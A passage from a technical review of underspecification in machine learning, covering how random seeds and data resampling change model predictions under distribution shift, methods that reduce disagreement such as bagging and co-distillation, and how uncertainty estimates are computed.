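Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/*D*. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, the counts fit both a transmission rate of 0.3 with an infectious period of ten days (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2) and a transmission rate of 0.7 with a period of two days (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2). In the full model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value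 of *D* in the fitting procedure. They generated the data from the model itself, so the forecasts diverge even though the form of the model is exactly right. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

The second example is a network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights *W* are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the second-layer weights θ:

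$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx)$$

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. If the network has more hidden units than training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and the analysis uses the smallest one. When the network and the dataset are both very large, two random draws of *W* give models with the same error on familiar data, but their predictions differ almost as much as is possible for two models with that error.

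D'Amour and colleagues then pick one draw of *W* and calculate a small constant that, when added to every input, harms that particular model. It can triple the model's error while leaving a model with another draw almost unaffected, because the direction in which each model is weak depends on its random weights. Equally good models can therefore have different weaknesses. Because the constant is a worst-case shift, the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary shift would affect a model this way.

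In the third example, D'Amour and colleagues predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants, using real data from the UK Biobank, a large British medical database. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so analysts group them and keep one variant from each group. The researchers built 1,000 predictors that differed in which variants they kept. All did about equally well on the mostly British training population, but their errors varied far more on people classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Choosing variants by the usual rule gave slightly better predictions than choosing at random for the British group, and no better for the non-British group.

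### Stress tests on large models

For deep networks, nobody can write down the set of equally good models, so D'Amour and colleagues sample it by retraining. They first confirm that all runs score nearly the same on familiar data. Then they apply stress tests, each of which checks a behaviour that the intended use requires. These tests may compare performance across subgroups, use shifted data, or change one detail of an input and record how the output responds.

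A wide spread alone is not enough evidence of underspecification, so D'Amour and colleagues also check whether scores on familiar inputs predict stress-test scores. If they did, some runs would simply be better than others. Finally, they look for consistent differences between runs that random error could not explain.

They applied this to two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a common network, 50 times on ImageNet. The second classifier was a Big Transfer (BiT) model, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, which they fine-tuned 30 times from the same starting point. Some stress tests used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage, such as pixelation. Another used ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

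| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on undamaged ones, but only about three times as large on images with changed brightness. A run's accuracy on undamaged images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. The larger BiT model was much more accurate on every stress test, but its accuracy still varied with the seed.

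Accuracy on ObjectNet varied little between runs, but many individual predictions changed. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images, so for a user relying on one ObjectNet prediction, a different seed would have changed the answer about half the time. Pairs of BiT runs disagreed on 6.4% and 25.3%. Much of this increase goes along with the higher error rate on ObjectNet. ResNet-50's disagreement rate was about two thirds of its error rate on both tests. Jiang and colleagues have studied this link between disagreement and error as a way to estimate accuracy without labels.

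The evidence from medical images is weaker, because the samples were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model ten times to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, then tested it on a type of camera that was absent from training. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the difference in spread was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.007) even after they accounted for the new camera's smaller test set (287 images, against 3,712). Two runs with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one, so the seed also affected how far a user could trust the predicted probabilities.

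The other medical model classifies skin conditions. Across ten runs, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues examined four skin types in an analysis they call exploratory. Random sampling could explain the variation in three of them, and the result for the fourth was suggestive (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

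D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large version of the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, giving 100 models per task. On one task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, every model's accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team also measured whether a model linked "he" and "she" to occupations according to how many women work in them, even when the sentence made the answer clear. The correlation with US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the design. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

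The pretraining seed still influenced models after fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar gender correlations and similar scores on HANS and related tests. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% and was at best a moderate predictor of performance on those tests. Performance on one stress test was usually a weak predictor of performance on another. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, and that comparing architectures requires several seeds.

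Their last case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood, which they usually measure during routine morning tests. Patients who need closer monitoring often have extra tests at other times, so the time of a test helps to predict kidney injury. But it partly reflects hospital routine, which may differ elsewhere.

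D'Amour and colleagues trained three network designs with five seeds each. On the original records, all 15 models had similar scores, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure adjusted for how rare the condition is. The scores fell and spread out when the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Some of this spread came from the different designs, but two models that differed only in seed also responded very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did equally well on records like those used in training.

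### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Two runs can get different scores on a test even if they are equally good. If both have low confidence on the same hundred images, one may get 53 right and the other 47 by chance. On another hundred images the order could reverse. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows how to separate this noise from real differences in quality, meaning accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test items came. Measuring that accuracy directly would require an unlimited test set.

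Let *V* be the variance across runs of the error rate on a test of *n* items, and let ε*ᵢ* be the share of runs that get item *i* wrong. Jordan proves that the following quantity is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

The term after the minus sign is the variance that would arise if each item were a separate biased coin toss, so that a run that gets one item wrong would be no more likely to get another wrong. Any variance beyond this means that errors tend to occur in the same runs, so some runs are better than others. The factor *n*/(*n* − 1) is a small correction.

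Jordan trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. The standard deviation across runs was 0.149 points, and it would have been 0.145 if each run's errors on different test images were independent. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, for real differences between runs. The runs were therefore almost equally good, and the highest scores were mostly due to luck with the particular test images.

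A simpler check gave the same result. Jordan split the test images into two halves and selected the quarter of runs with the best scores on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. But when he trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.52 points, so some runs really were better than others.

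He then trained 1,000 smaller ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.034 points. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection intended to follow the same distribution, it was 0.071 points. It was much larger on three shifted sets:

- 0.179 points on ObjectNet
- 0.181 points on ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images
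- 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings

The variance on each shifted set was at least six times that on ImageNet-V2. Some runs really were better than others at recognising drawings, although all were about equally good at ordinary photographs. The differences on drawings were still small in absolute terms, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points. Jordan estimates that the best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by a little over one percentage point on drawings. Runs that did well on drawings were also somewhat more likely to do well on ImageNet-R, but scores on other pairs of shifted sets were almost uncorrelated.

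Test-set noise cannot explain McCoy's results. If errors were independent, accuracy on a test of only 100 sentences would have a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, but McCoy and colleagues found 17 for swapped subjects and objects. Test-set noise also cannot explain the 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues found under pixelation, because that test uses tens of thousands of images.

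Networks with equal accuracy can still label individual images differently. When Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks for 128 passes, runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images on average. When he kept the seed the same and multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001, the resulting pairs disagreed on 5.14%. Training amplifies tiny differences until they change the final predictions about as much as a new seed would. This result qualifies the earlier finding by Bhojanapalli and colleagues that starting every run from the same weights reduces disagreement. Jordan also varied one source of randomness at a time (the starting weights, the order of the data or the random alterations made to the training images) while fixing the other two. This reduced the variation in accuracy between short runs but made almost no difference to long ones.

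Runs can differ in true accuracy even without a distribution shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentence pairs with the same meaning. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, because the larger model's training was unstable.

Models with similar accuracy can also respond differently to tiny changes in the input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) compared ten networks that classify handwritten digits. Their accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For each of 100 images, a program tried to prove that no change smaller than a given size could alter the network's answer. It succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points. The experiment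 tested small changes to familiar images, not a distribution shift. The program also stopped after five minutes, so a failed proof doesn't mean there is a change that alters the answer.

### Benchmarks that find little effect of the seed

Results differ in some broader benchmarks. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as medical images from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from a new camera. With two datasets left out, the standard deviation across runs averaged 2.6% on OOD tests and 2.0% on in-distribution tests, so the seed clearly mattered, but only slightly more under shift. TableShift, a 2023 benchmark for tabular data by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, found that the seed had little effect.

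The type of shift may be part of the explanation. HANS isolates a few grammatical distinctions that the training data barely test, while a new hospital changes many things at once, and most of those changes may not affect the behavior that varies between seeds. The spread across seeds also differs between tests within a single experiment. In McCoy's 100 runs, the standard deviation was about 1 percentage point for passives and 17 for swapped subjects and objects. An average over many kinds of input can therefore hide a large effect on a few of them.

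WILDS also provides training data from several hospitals, cameras or other sources. A feature that predicts the answer in only one hospital will cause errors in the others, so training discourages its use. In the earlier linear example, a single training example with a nonzero second input would have determined the free weight and made the runs agree.

WILDS also includes separate OOD data for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Using this data can narrow the spread by removing models that handle shifts badly before the final test. McCoy and colleagues did not select models this way. Because WILDS also has several training sources, the two effects cannot be separated using its overall figures. A more direct test would be to train the same model with one source and with several, while keeping the selection method fixed.

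The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds measures how much overall performance varies, but it can be small even when many individual predictions change. ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, although pairs of runs disagreed on half the images.

### Newer language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the older findings on pretraining seeds, but the results for fine-tuning are mixed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tunes Pythia, a family of small open language models, on text about invented people, cities and countries. It uses two model sizes, each with ten public versions that differ only in their pretraining seed. The text states every individual fact. The OOD test questions require combining two facts, and training never combined them for the people in the test. None of the models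 could answer these questions before fine-tuning.

Afterwards, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. The larger models did better overall but varied more between seeds. The researchers then trained the worst of the smaller models to imitate the internal activity of a strong one. This raised its score to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control treatment at the same layer. Every treated run beat every control run, which is good evidence that much of the difference between seeds came from what the models had learned in pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues had found a similar lasting effect of pretraining in BERT.

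Larger models may still agree more on ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token (a word or part of a word). During training, the models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged. Larger models later converged again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rarer words and words that carry more of the meaning. These results are compatible with the wider gap between the larger Pythia models, because two models can agree on most next words and still differ in how well they combine facts.

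In a larger model, fine-tuning seeds had a fairly small effect. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports three runs of Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. At the end of training, the standard deviation across runs was 0.2 points on one mathematics test and 1.3 on a harder one. On tests of science, general knowledge, coding, following instructions and avoiding false statements, it was between 0.4 and 1.6 points. Several of these figures were above 2 halfway through training. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and all started from the same pretrained weights. The tests outside mathematics were also out-of-distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data, since pretraining covers a much wider range of text.

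*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a much larger effect in language models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. One configuration was retrained with three seeds, and its average scores on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the second run, the logic score was 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 in the others, and 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3%. All three runs reasoned in Greek. The experiment had no separate test on in-distribution inputs, so it cannot show whether distribution shift made the differences larger.

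The 7.7-point gap between seeds was larger than any effect of the data or training recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. They calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources to run either number of seeds.

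## Retraining on a different sample of the data, and training methods that reduce disagreement

All the runs in a seed experiment learn from the same examples. But people often retrain a model because they have new data, and new data can change predictions in ways that a new seed would not. Suppose a training set contains a single molecule with an unusual ring structure, and a model needs that example to correctly label a new molecule with the same ring. Runs with different seeds all learn from the example, so they may agree on the new molecule. A different sample of the data might leave the example out, and the prediction could change.

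The bootstrap simulates such resampling with a single dataset by drawing *N* examples at random, with replacement, from a set of *N*. Some examples therefore appear several times and others not at all. Any given example has about a 37% chance of being left out of a bootstrap sample. The molecule with the unusual ring has a 47% chance of appearing in only one of two such samples.

For a model that predicts a number, the variance between runs with different data and different seeds splits into two parts:

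$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{seed}}$$

Here *V*<sub>data</sub> measures how much the average prediction over all seeds changes from one data sample to another, and *V*<sub>seed</sub> is the average variance between seeds on the same sample. A seed experiment estimates only *V*<sub>seed</sub>.

### Ten retrainings on nine chemistry datasets

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small neural networks to answer yes-or-no questions about molecules and materials, such as whether a compound enters the brain from the blood. The nine training sets had 304 to 4,658 examples. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, each on its own bootstrap sample, and compared all 45 pairs on the same test set. The networks' starting weights also differed, so the results include some seed variation.

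Two runs differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they gave different labels to 8.0 to 21.8% of the test items. On BACE, a dataset of possible inhibitors of an enzyme, accuracy differed by 1.8 points and 16.1% of the labels changed. Using more data from the same source reduced disagreement only a little. When the BACE training pool grew from 200 to 968 molecules, the disagreement rate fell from 18.2% to 16.1%.

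Predictions were less stable for rare classes. In one blood–brain barrier dataset, 78% of the test molecules cross the barrier. The disagreement rate was 5.2% for molecules that cross and 18.0% for those that do not.

The paper describes its main figures as averages over three random splits into training and test data, but they match the appendix's figures for one split. Averaging all three gives almost the same range, 8.3 to 21.8%. The choice of datasets is also slightly unclear. Prastalo and Jablonka started with 17 and kept those on which the network beat always guessing the most common answer by at least five points, yet they excluded one on which it did so by 11.9 points.

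Disagreement also changes which molecules a laboratory would test next. On AMES, a dataset of whether compounds cause mutations, two runs' lists of the ten most likely positives shared fewer than one molecule on average. However, 89% of the listed molecules were positive. The test set contained hundreds of positives, so two lists could share few molecules and both be mostly correct. Low overlap would matter more in a search where only a few candidates are worth making.

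### Averaging over seeds and averaging over data

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic weight averaging did not consistently reduce this disagreement. Compared with ordinary training, their effects on the disagreement rate ranged from a 22.3% reduction to a 12.5% increase. Monte Carlo dropout averages repeated predictions from one network, switching off a random set of units each time. Stochastic weight averaging takes the mean of a network's weights at several points late in training.

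All three use a single sample of the data. Averaging *K* networks trained on that sample reduces the variance only to *V*<sub>data</sub> + *V*<sub>seed</sub>/*K*. Since ensembles of five changed the disagreement rate little on most of these datasets, *V*<sub>data</sub> was probably larger than *V*<sub>seed</sub>.

Bagging trains each of the *K* networks on a separate bootstrap sample and averages their predictions, which reduces the variance to (*V*<sub>data</sub> + *V*<sub>seed</sub>)/*K*. The typical difference between two runs is proportional to the standard deviation, so it should fall by 29% (1 − 1/√2) with two networks and by 55% (1 − 1/√5) with five. Prastalo and Jablonka found reductions of 29 to 32% with two networks and 55 to 58% with five on three datasets where the networks predicted a quantity, such as solubility. On the nine yes-or-no datasets, bagging with five networks cut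 label flips by 40 to 54% without reducing accuracy.

The close match with this formula also suggests that the experiment overstates what bagging would achieve on new data. Every bagged model draws its bootstrap samples from the same pool, so with enough networks any two bagged models would agree almost perfectly. Retraining on new measurements changes the pool, and bagging cannot average out that change. Bagging also used more of the data, since five bootstrap samples together cover about 99% of the pool, while an ordinary run or a deep ensemble in this experiment trained on about 63%. A fairer test would give every method one bootstrap sample and let bagging resample within it.

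### Training two networks to agree

Another way to reduce disagreement is to train two networks together and penalise differences between their predictions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues developed a version of this method, called co-distillation, to reduce disagreement between seeds. Both networks learn from the same data but start from different weights. Training minimises

$$L = L_A + L_B + \lambda\, D(p_A, p_B)$$

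where *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> are the networks' ordinary errors, *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are their predicted probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *D* is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they move apart. After training, the user keeps only one network. Training costs twice as much as usual, but making predictions costs no more.

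A model's confidence gap on an input is the difference between its two highest probabilities. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two models can give an input different labels only if the total difference between their probabilities is at least as large as the smaller of their confidence gaps. Disagreement therefore becomes less likely if the models' probabilities move closer together or the gaps widen. Co-distillation brings the probabilities together, and an extra term that rewards confidence widens the gaps.

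With both terms, the disagreement rate between separate runs fell from 15.2% to 11.1% on ImageNet and from 26.8% to 17.1% on CIFAR-100. Across five image datasets, disagreement fell by 22 to 46%, and average accuracy did not fall on any of them. Co-distillation alone achieved most of the reduction. On CIFAR-100 it also narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.2 to 11.4 points, whereas rewarding confidence alone widened it. The figures are slightly biased in the method's favour, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues report the settings that gave the lowest disagreement.

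Prastalo and Jablonka adapted this approach to variation in the data. Their method, twin-bootstrap, trains the two networks on separate bootstrap samples, which share about 40% of the pool, and averages their predictions. Each network learns the labels in its own sample, but the penalty covers the inputs in both. Each network therefore also moves towards the other's predictions on examples whose labels it has not seen.

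The table compares disagreement rates, in per cent, with the computing cost of each method relative to one ordinary run.

| Dataset | Ordinary (1×) | Bagging, two networks (2×) | Twin-bootstrap (2×) | Deep ensemble of five (5×) | Bagging, five networks (5×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury (DILI) | 16.8 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 17.0 | 8.4 |
| Liver enzyme (CYP2D6) | 13.3 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 13.4 | 6.1 |
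| Drug transport (Pgp) | 10.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 5.9 |
| Enzyme inhibition (BACE) | 16.1 | 13.4 | 5.7 | 15.8 | 9.7 |
| Light emission (TADF) | 12.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Heat resistance (MOF-thermal) | 21.8 | 16.0 | 7.7 | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| Blood–brain barrier (BBB-Martins) | 8.0 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Blood–brain barrier (BBBP) | 8.5 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Mutations (AMES) | 15.2 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 14.6 | 8.0 |

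Prastalo and Jablonka chose the penalty strength on BACE alone, so the other eight datasets are a fairer test. With equal compute, twin-bootstrap had less disagreement than bagging on seven of them. The eighth, on liver injury, had only 76 test molecules and showed no clear difference. Twin-bootstrap also had less disagreement than five-network bagging on five of the eight, with less than half the compute.

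Twin-bootstrap also trains on more of the pool than an ordinary run, but much of its reduction in disagreement must come from the penalty itself. A variant that trained both networks on the same bootstrap sample, and so used no extra data, still reduced disagreement by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eleven datasets, compared with 7.7 points for twin-bootstrap.

A strong penalty can reduce accuracy, which the disagreement rate does not measure. Twin-bootstrap lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and by 7.1 points on MOF-thermal, a dataset on the heat stability of porous crystals. A much weaker penalty on that dataset restored the accuracy and still reduced disagreement by 9.2 points compared with ordinary training.

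The penalty chosen on BACE failed badly on pretrained networks. ChemBERTa is a network pretrained on molecules written as text. With λ = 300, its accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points, and disagreement rose by 10 to 16 points on three of six datasets. On a fourth, BBBP, disagreement fell only because the network gave every molecule the most common label. The accuracy of a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to classify bird photographs fell from 87.6% to 61.8%.

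Tuning the penalty again for each type of network gave λ = 10 for both. With this value, disagreement fell by 1.3 to 5.4 points on all six chemistry datasets and from 11.1% to 5.0% on the bird photographs, with little loss of accuracy. Anyone who applies the method to a new type of network therefore has to check accuracy and retune the penalty, a setting that bagging doesn't have.

### Finding the predictions that are likely to change

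A laboratory that cannot replace its model can still use retraining to decide which predictions a person should check. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test items by how much their predictions varied between retrainings. The most variable 30% of items contained 58 to 100% of all label flips when the ranking used ten retrainings, and 48 to 83% when it used only one extra retraining. The paper's summary attributes the higher range to a single extra retraining, but the detailed results show that it came from all ten. The higher range is also optimistic because the same ten runs were used both to rank the items and to count the flips.

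A ranking that takes less compute uses the entropy of one model's output, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly across the labels. The top tenth by entropy contained 21 to 47% of flips, and the top tenth by disagreement contained 25 to 60%. The difference was about one percentage point on the liver injury dataset and 3.5 to 13.4 points on the other eight.

An ensemble can also abstain when its members disagree. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, train several networks from different seeds and have each vote for a label. The ensemble answers only if a lead at least as large as the observed one would occur no more than 5% of the time if the top two labels were equally likely to receive each vote. With ten networks and two labels, at least nine votes must agree. Five networks can never meet this standard, because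 all five votes would agree 6.25% of the time if the two labels were equally likely.

The test guarantees that, for any input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one the training procedure gives most often, though that label may still be wrong.

Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, most of them financial or medical. Among 24 ordinary networks, at least two disagreed on 3.7 to 57.0% of test items, depending on the dataset. Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never disagreed when they made a prediction. Ensembles of ten abstained on 2.6 to 29.1% of items, and ensembles of twenty on 1.4 to 16.5%. The highest rates were on a German credit dataset with only 800 training examples. Black and colleagues did not count it as a disagreement when one ensemble made a prediction and another abstained.

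They also found no contradictions when each network's training data omitted a single example. This is a much smaller change than a bootstrap sample, which omits about 37% of the examples. Omitting one example may also act partly like changing the seed, since Jordan found that changing one starting weight by 0.1% altered about as many predictions as a new seed did.

Disagreement between seeds can also give some warning of how new data will change predictions. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on data about income, credit and mortgages. They retrained on the original data, kept the models that performed about equally well, and flagged every test case on which any two of them disagreed. They compared these cases with the predictions that changed after a data update. A small update increased the training data from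 95% of the dataset to all of it, and a large one from half to all.

The flagged cases included 73 to 91% of the predictions that changed after a small update, but only 44 to 68% of those that changed after a large one. All the retained models had agreed on the other 32 to 56%. This is direct evidence that new data can change predictions that looked stable across seeds, although a larger set of models might have flagged more of them.

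Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that predictions are more sensitive to changes in the model than to data updates. Their comparison is uneven, because a case counts as unstable if any two models in the set disagree, while an update compares one old model with one new one. Even so, on two of the three datasets, large updates changed more of the ordinary networks' predictions than were unstable across the set. In a type of network designed to represent its own uncertainty, 10 to 14% of cases were unstable, compared with 2.1 to 5.3% in ordinary networks.

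### Data-sample disagreement on OOD inputs

The experiments above measured disagreement mainly on test data similar to the training data. Prastalo and Jablonka state that their measure does not describe stability under distribution shift, which requires a separate test. Their bird photographs come from Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers often use to study changes in background, but they report disagreement only on images similar to the training images.

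One table in the paper's appendix includes an OOD test, though the paper does not describe the test or give its absolute disagreement rates. On seven datasets with separate OOD results, twin-bootstrap with a tuned penalty reduced disagreement by 3.2 to 11.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Since a rate cannot fall below zero, the original rates must have been at least as large as these reductions. On the two blood–brain barrier datasets, ordinary runs must have disagreed on at least about 11.6% of the OOD molecules, compared with 8.0% and 8.5% of the familiar ones.

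*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) describes a predictor, trained on ImageNet, that estimates where the internal representations of a set of models will disagree. The predictor could still estimate this disagreement on other datasets and under several distribution shifts, though its accuracy varied between them. The experiment did not resample the training data.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) lists stability under bootstrap resampling and across seeds as requirements, but only for familiar inputs.

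Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, analyzed mathematically how training data and random seed each affect disagreement on shifted inputs. They studied the same type of one-hidden-layer network as D'Amour and colleagues, with random first-layer weights that stay fixed. They compared pairs of networks that had the same training data but different random weights, and pairs that had the same random weights but different training data. They measured disagreement as the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions.

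When the hidden layer is far wider than the input and training has no penalty on large weights, the disagreement caused by the random weights approaches zero, but the disagreement caused by the training sample does not. The result covers only this simple kind of network, whose first layer is not trained. Retraining such a network with only new seeds would give almost perfect agreement on shifted inputs, even though a new training sample would still change the predictions.

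## Tests of whether stated uncertainty warns of failure on shifted data

Someone with a single trained model has only the uncertainty in its output to warn them that a prediction is unreliable. Researchers test this warning by giving a model shifted inputs and checking whether its uncertainty rises as its errors do. These tests mostly compare uncertainty with correctness, so they give only indirect evidence of whether retraining would change an uncertain prediction.

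### How the main methods estimate uncertainty

A classifier computes a score *z* for each label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest estimate of certainty is the highest of these probabilities, called the confidence. Entropy uses all of them:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy of a network's predicted probabilities is zero when one label has all the probability. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, Garcez and Weyde, 2025) describes a handwritten 6 for which a network gave "6" a probability of 49.5% and "5" a probability of 49.1%. The answer was right, but the entropy was about 1.1 bits, slightly more than for a fair coin toss.

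Temperature scaling divides a trained model's scores by a constant *T*, which engineers choose so that the resulting probabilities fit held-out familiar data. With two labels and a score gap of 5, *T* = 2.5 lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 88.1%. If such answers are right 88% of the time on familiar inputs but only 60% after a shift, the correct *T* for the shifted inputs would be about 12, which engineers could not determine from the familiar data.

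Dropout sampling (the Monte Carlo dropout described earlier) averages predictions from different parts of one trained network, so it does not show what a new training run would have learned. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution for each weight during training, then averages the predictions made with weights drawn from those distributions.

A deep ensemble samples separate training runs. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that computation and memory use grow in proportion to the number of members, while the original experiments with the method showed little improvement beyond ten.

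Other methods are designed to make a single network less certain as inputs move away from its training data. They first have to prevent feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input the same internal representation as a familiar one. In the earlier example of boats and cars, a network that has learned to use only the background may represent a boat in a driveway the same way as a car, in which case no later step can tell them apart.

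The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) addresses this by limiting how much each hidden layer can stretch the differences between inputs. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input, a small enough correction cannot cancel the input, so different inputs also stay apart. For an internal representation *f*(*x*), the aim is to satisfy

$$c_1\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \le \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert \le c_2\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

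The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from having large effects. SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Each prediction takes only one pass through the network, so SNGP takes far less computation to use than an ensemble.

### Disagreement and shared doubt within an ensemble

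An ensemble can be uncertain because its members disagree or because each member is unsure. The entropy of the averaged prediction separates into these two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

Here *M* is the number of members, *p*<sub>m</sub> contains the probabilities from member *m*, and *p̄* is the average of *p*<sub>m</sub> over all members. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy. The second, *I*, is the mutual information, which is zero when all members give identical probabilities and increases as their probabilities differ more.

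The table shows three ways in which two models can produce an average of 50% for each of two labels. Entropies are in bits.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident disagreement | 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Shared doubt | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Narrow disagreement | 51% / 49% | 49% / 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

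Practitioners often treat mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Neither is enough to judge reproducibility. When two models disagree confidently, each has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so someone with only one of them gets no warning. When they disagree narrowly, they return different labels although the mutual information is almost zero. The total entropy is high in both cases, but it is equally high when the models give the same uncertain prediction.

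### What the usual scores measure and miss

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into buckets by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}_s - \mathrm{conf}_s\right|$$

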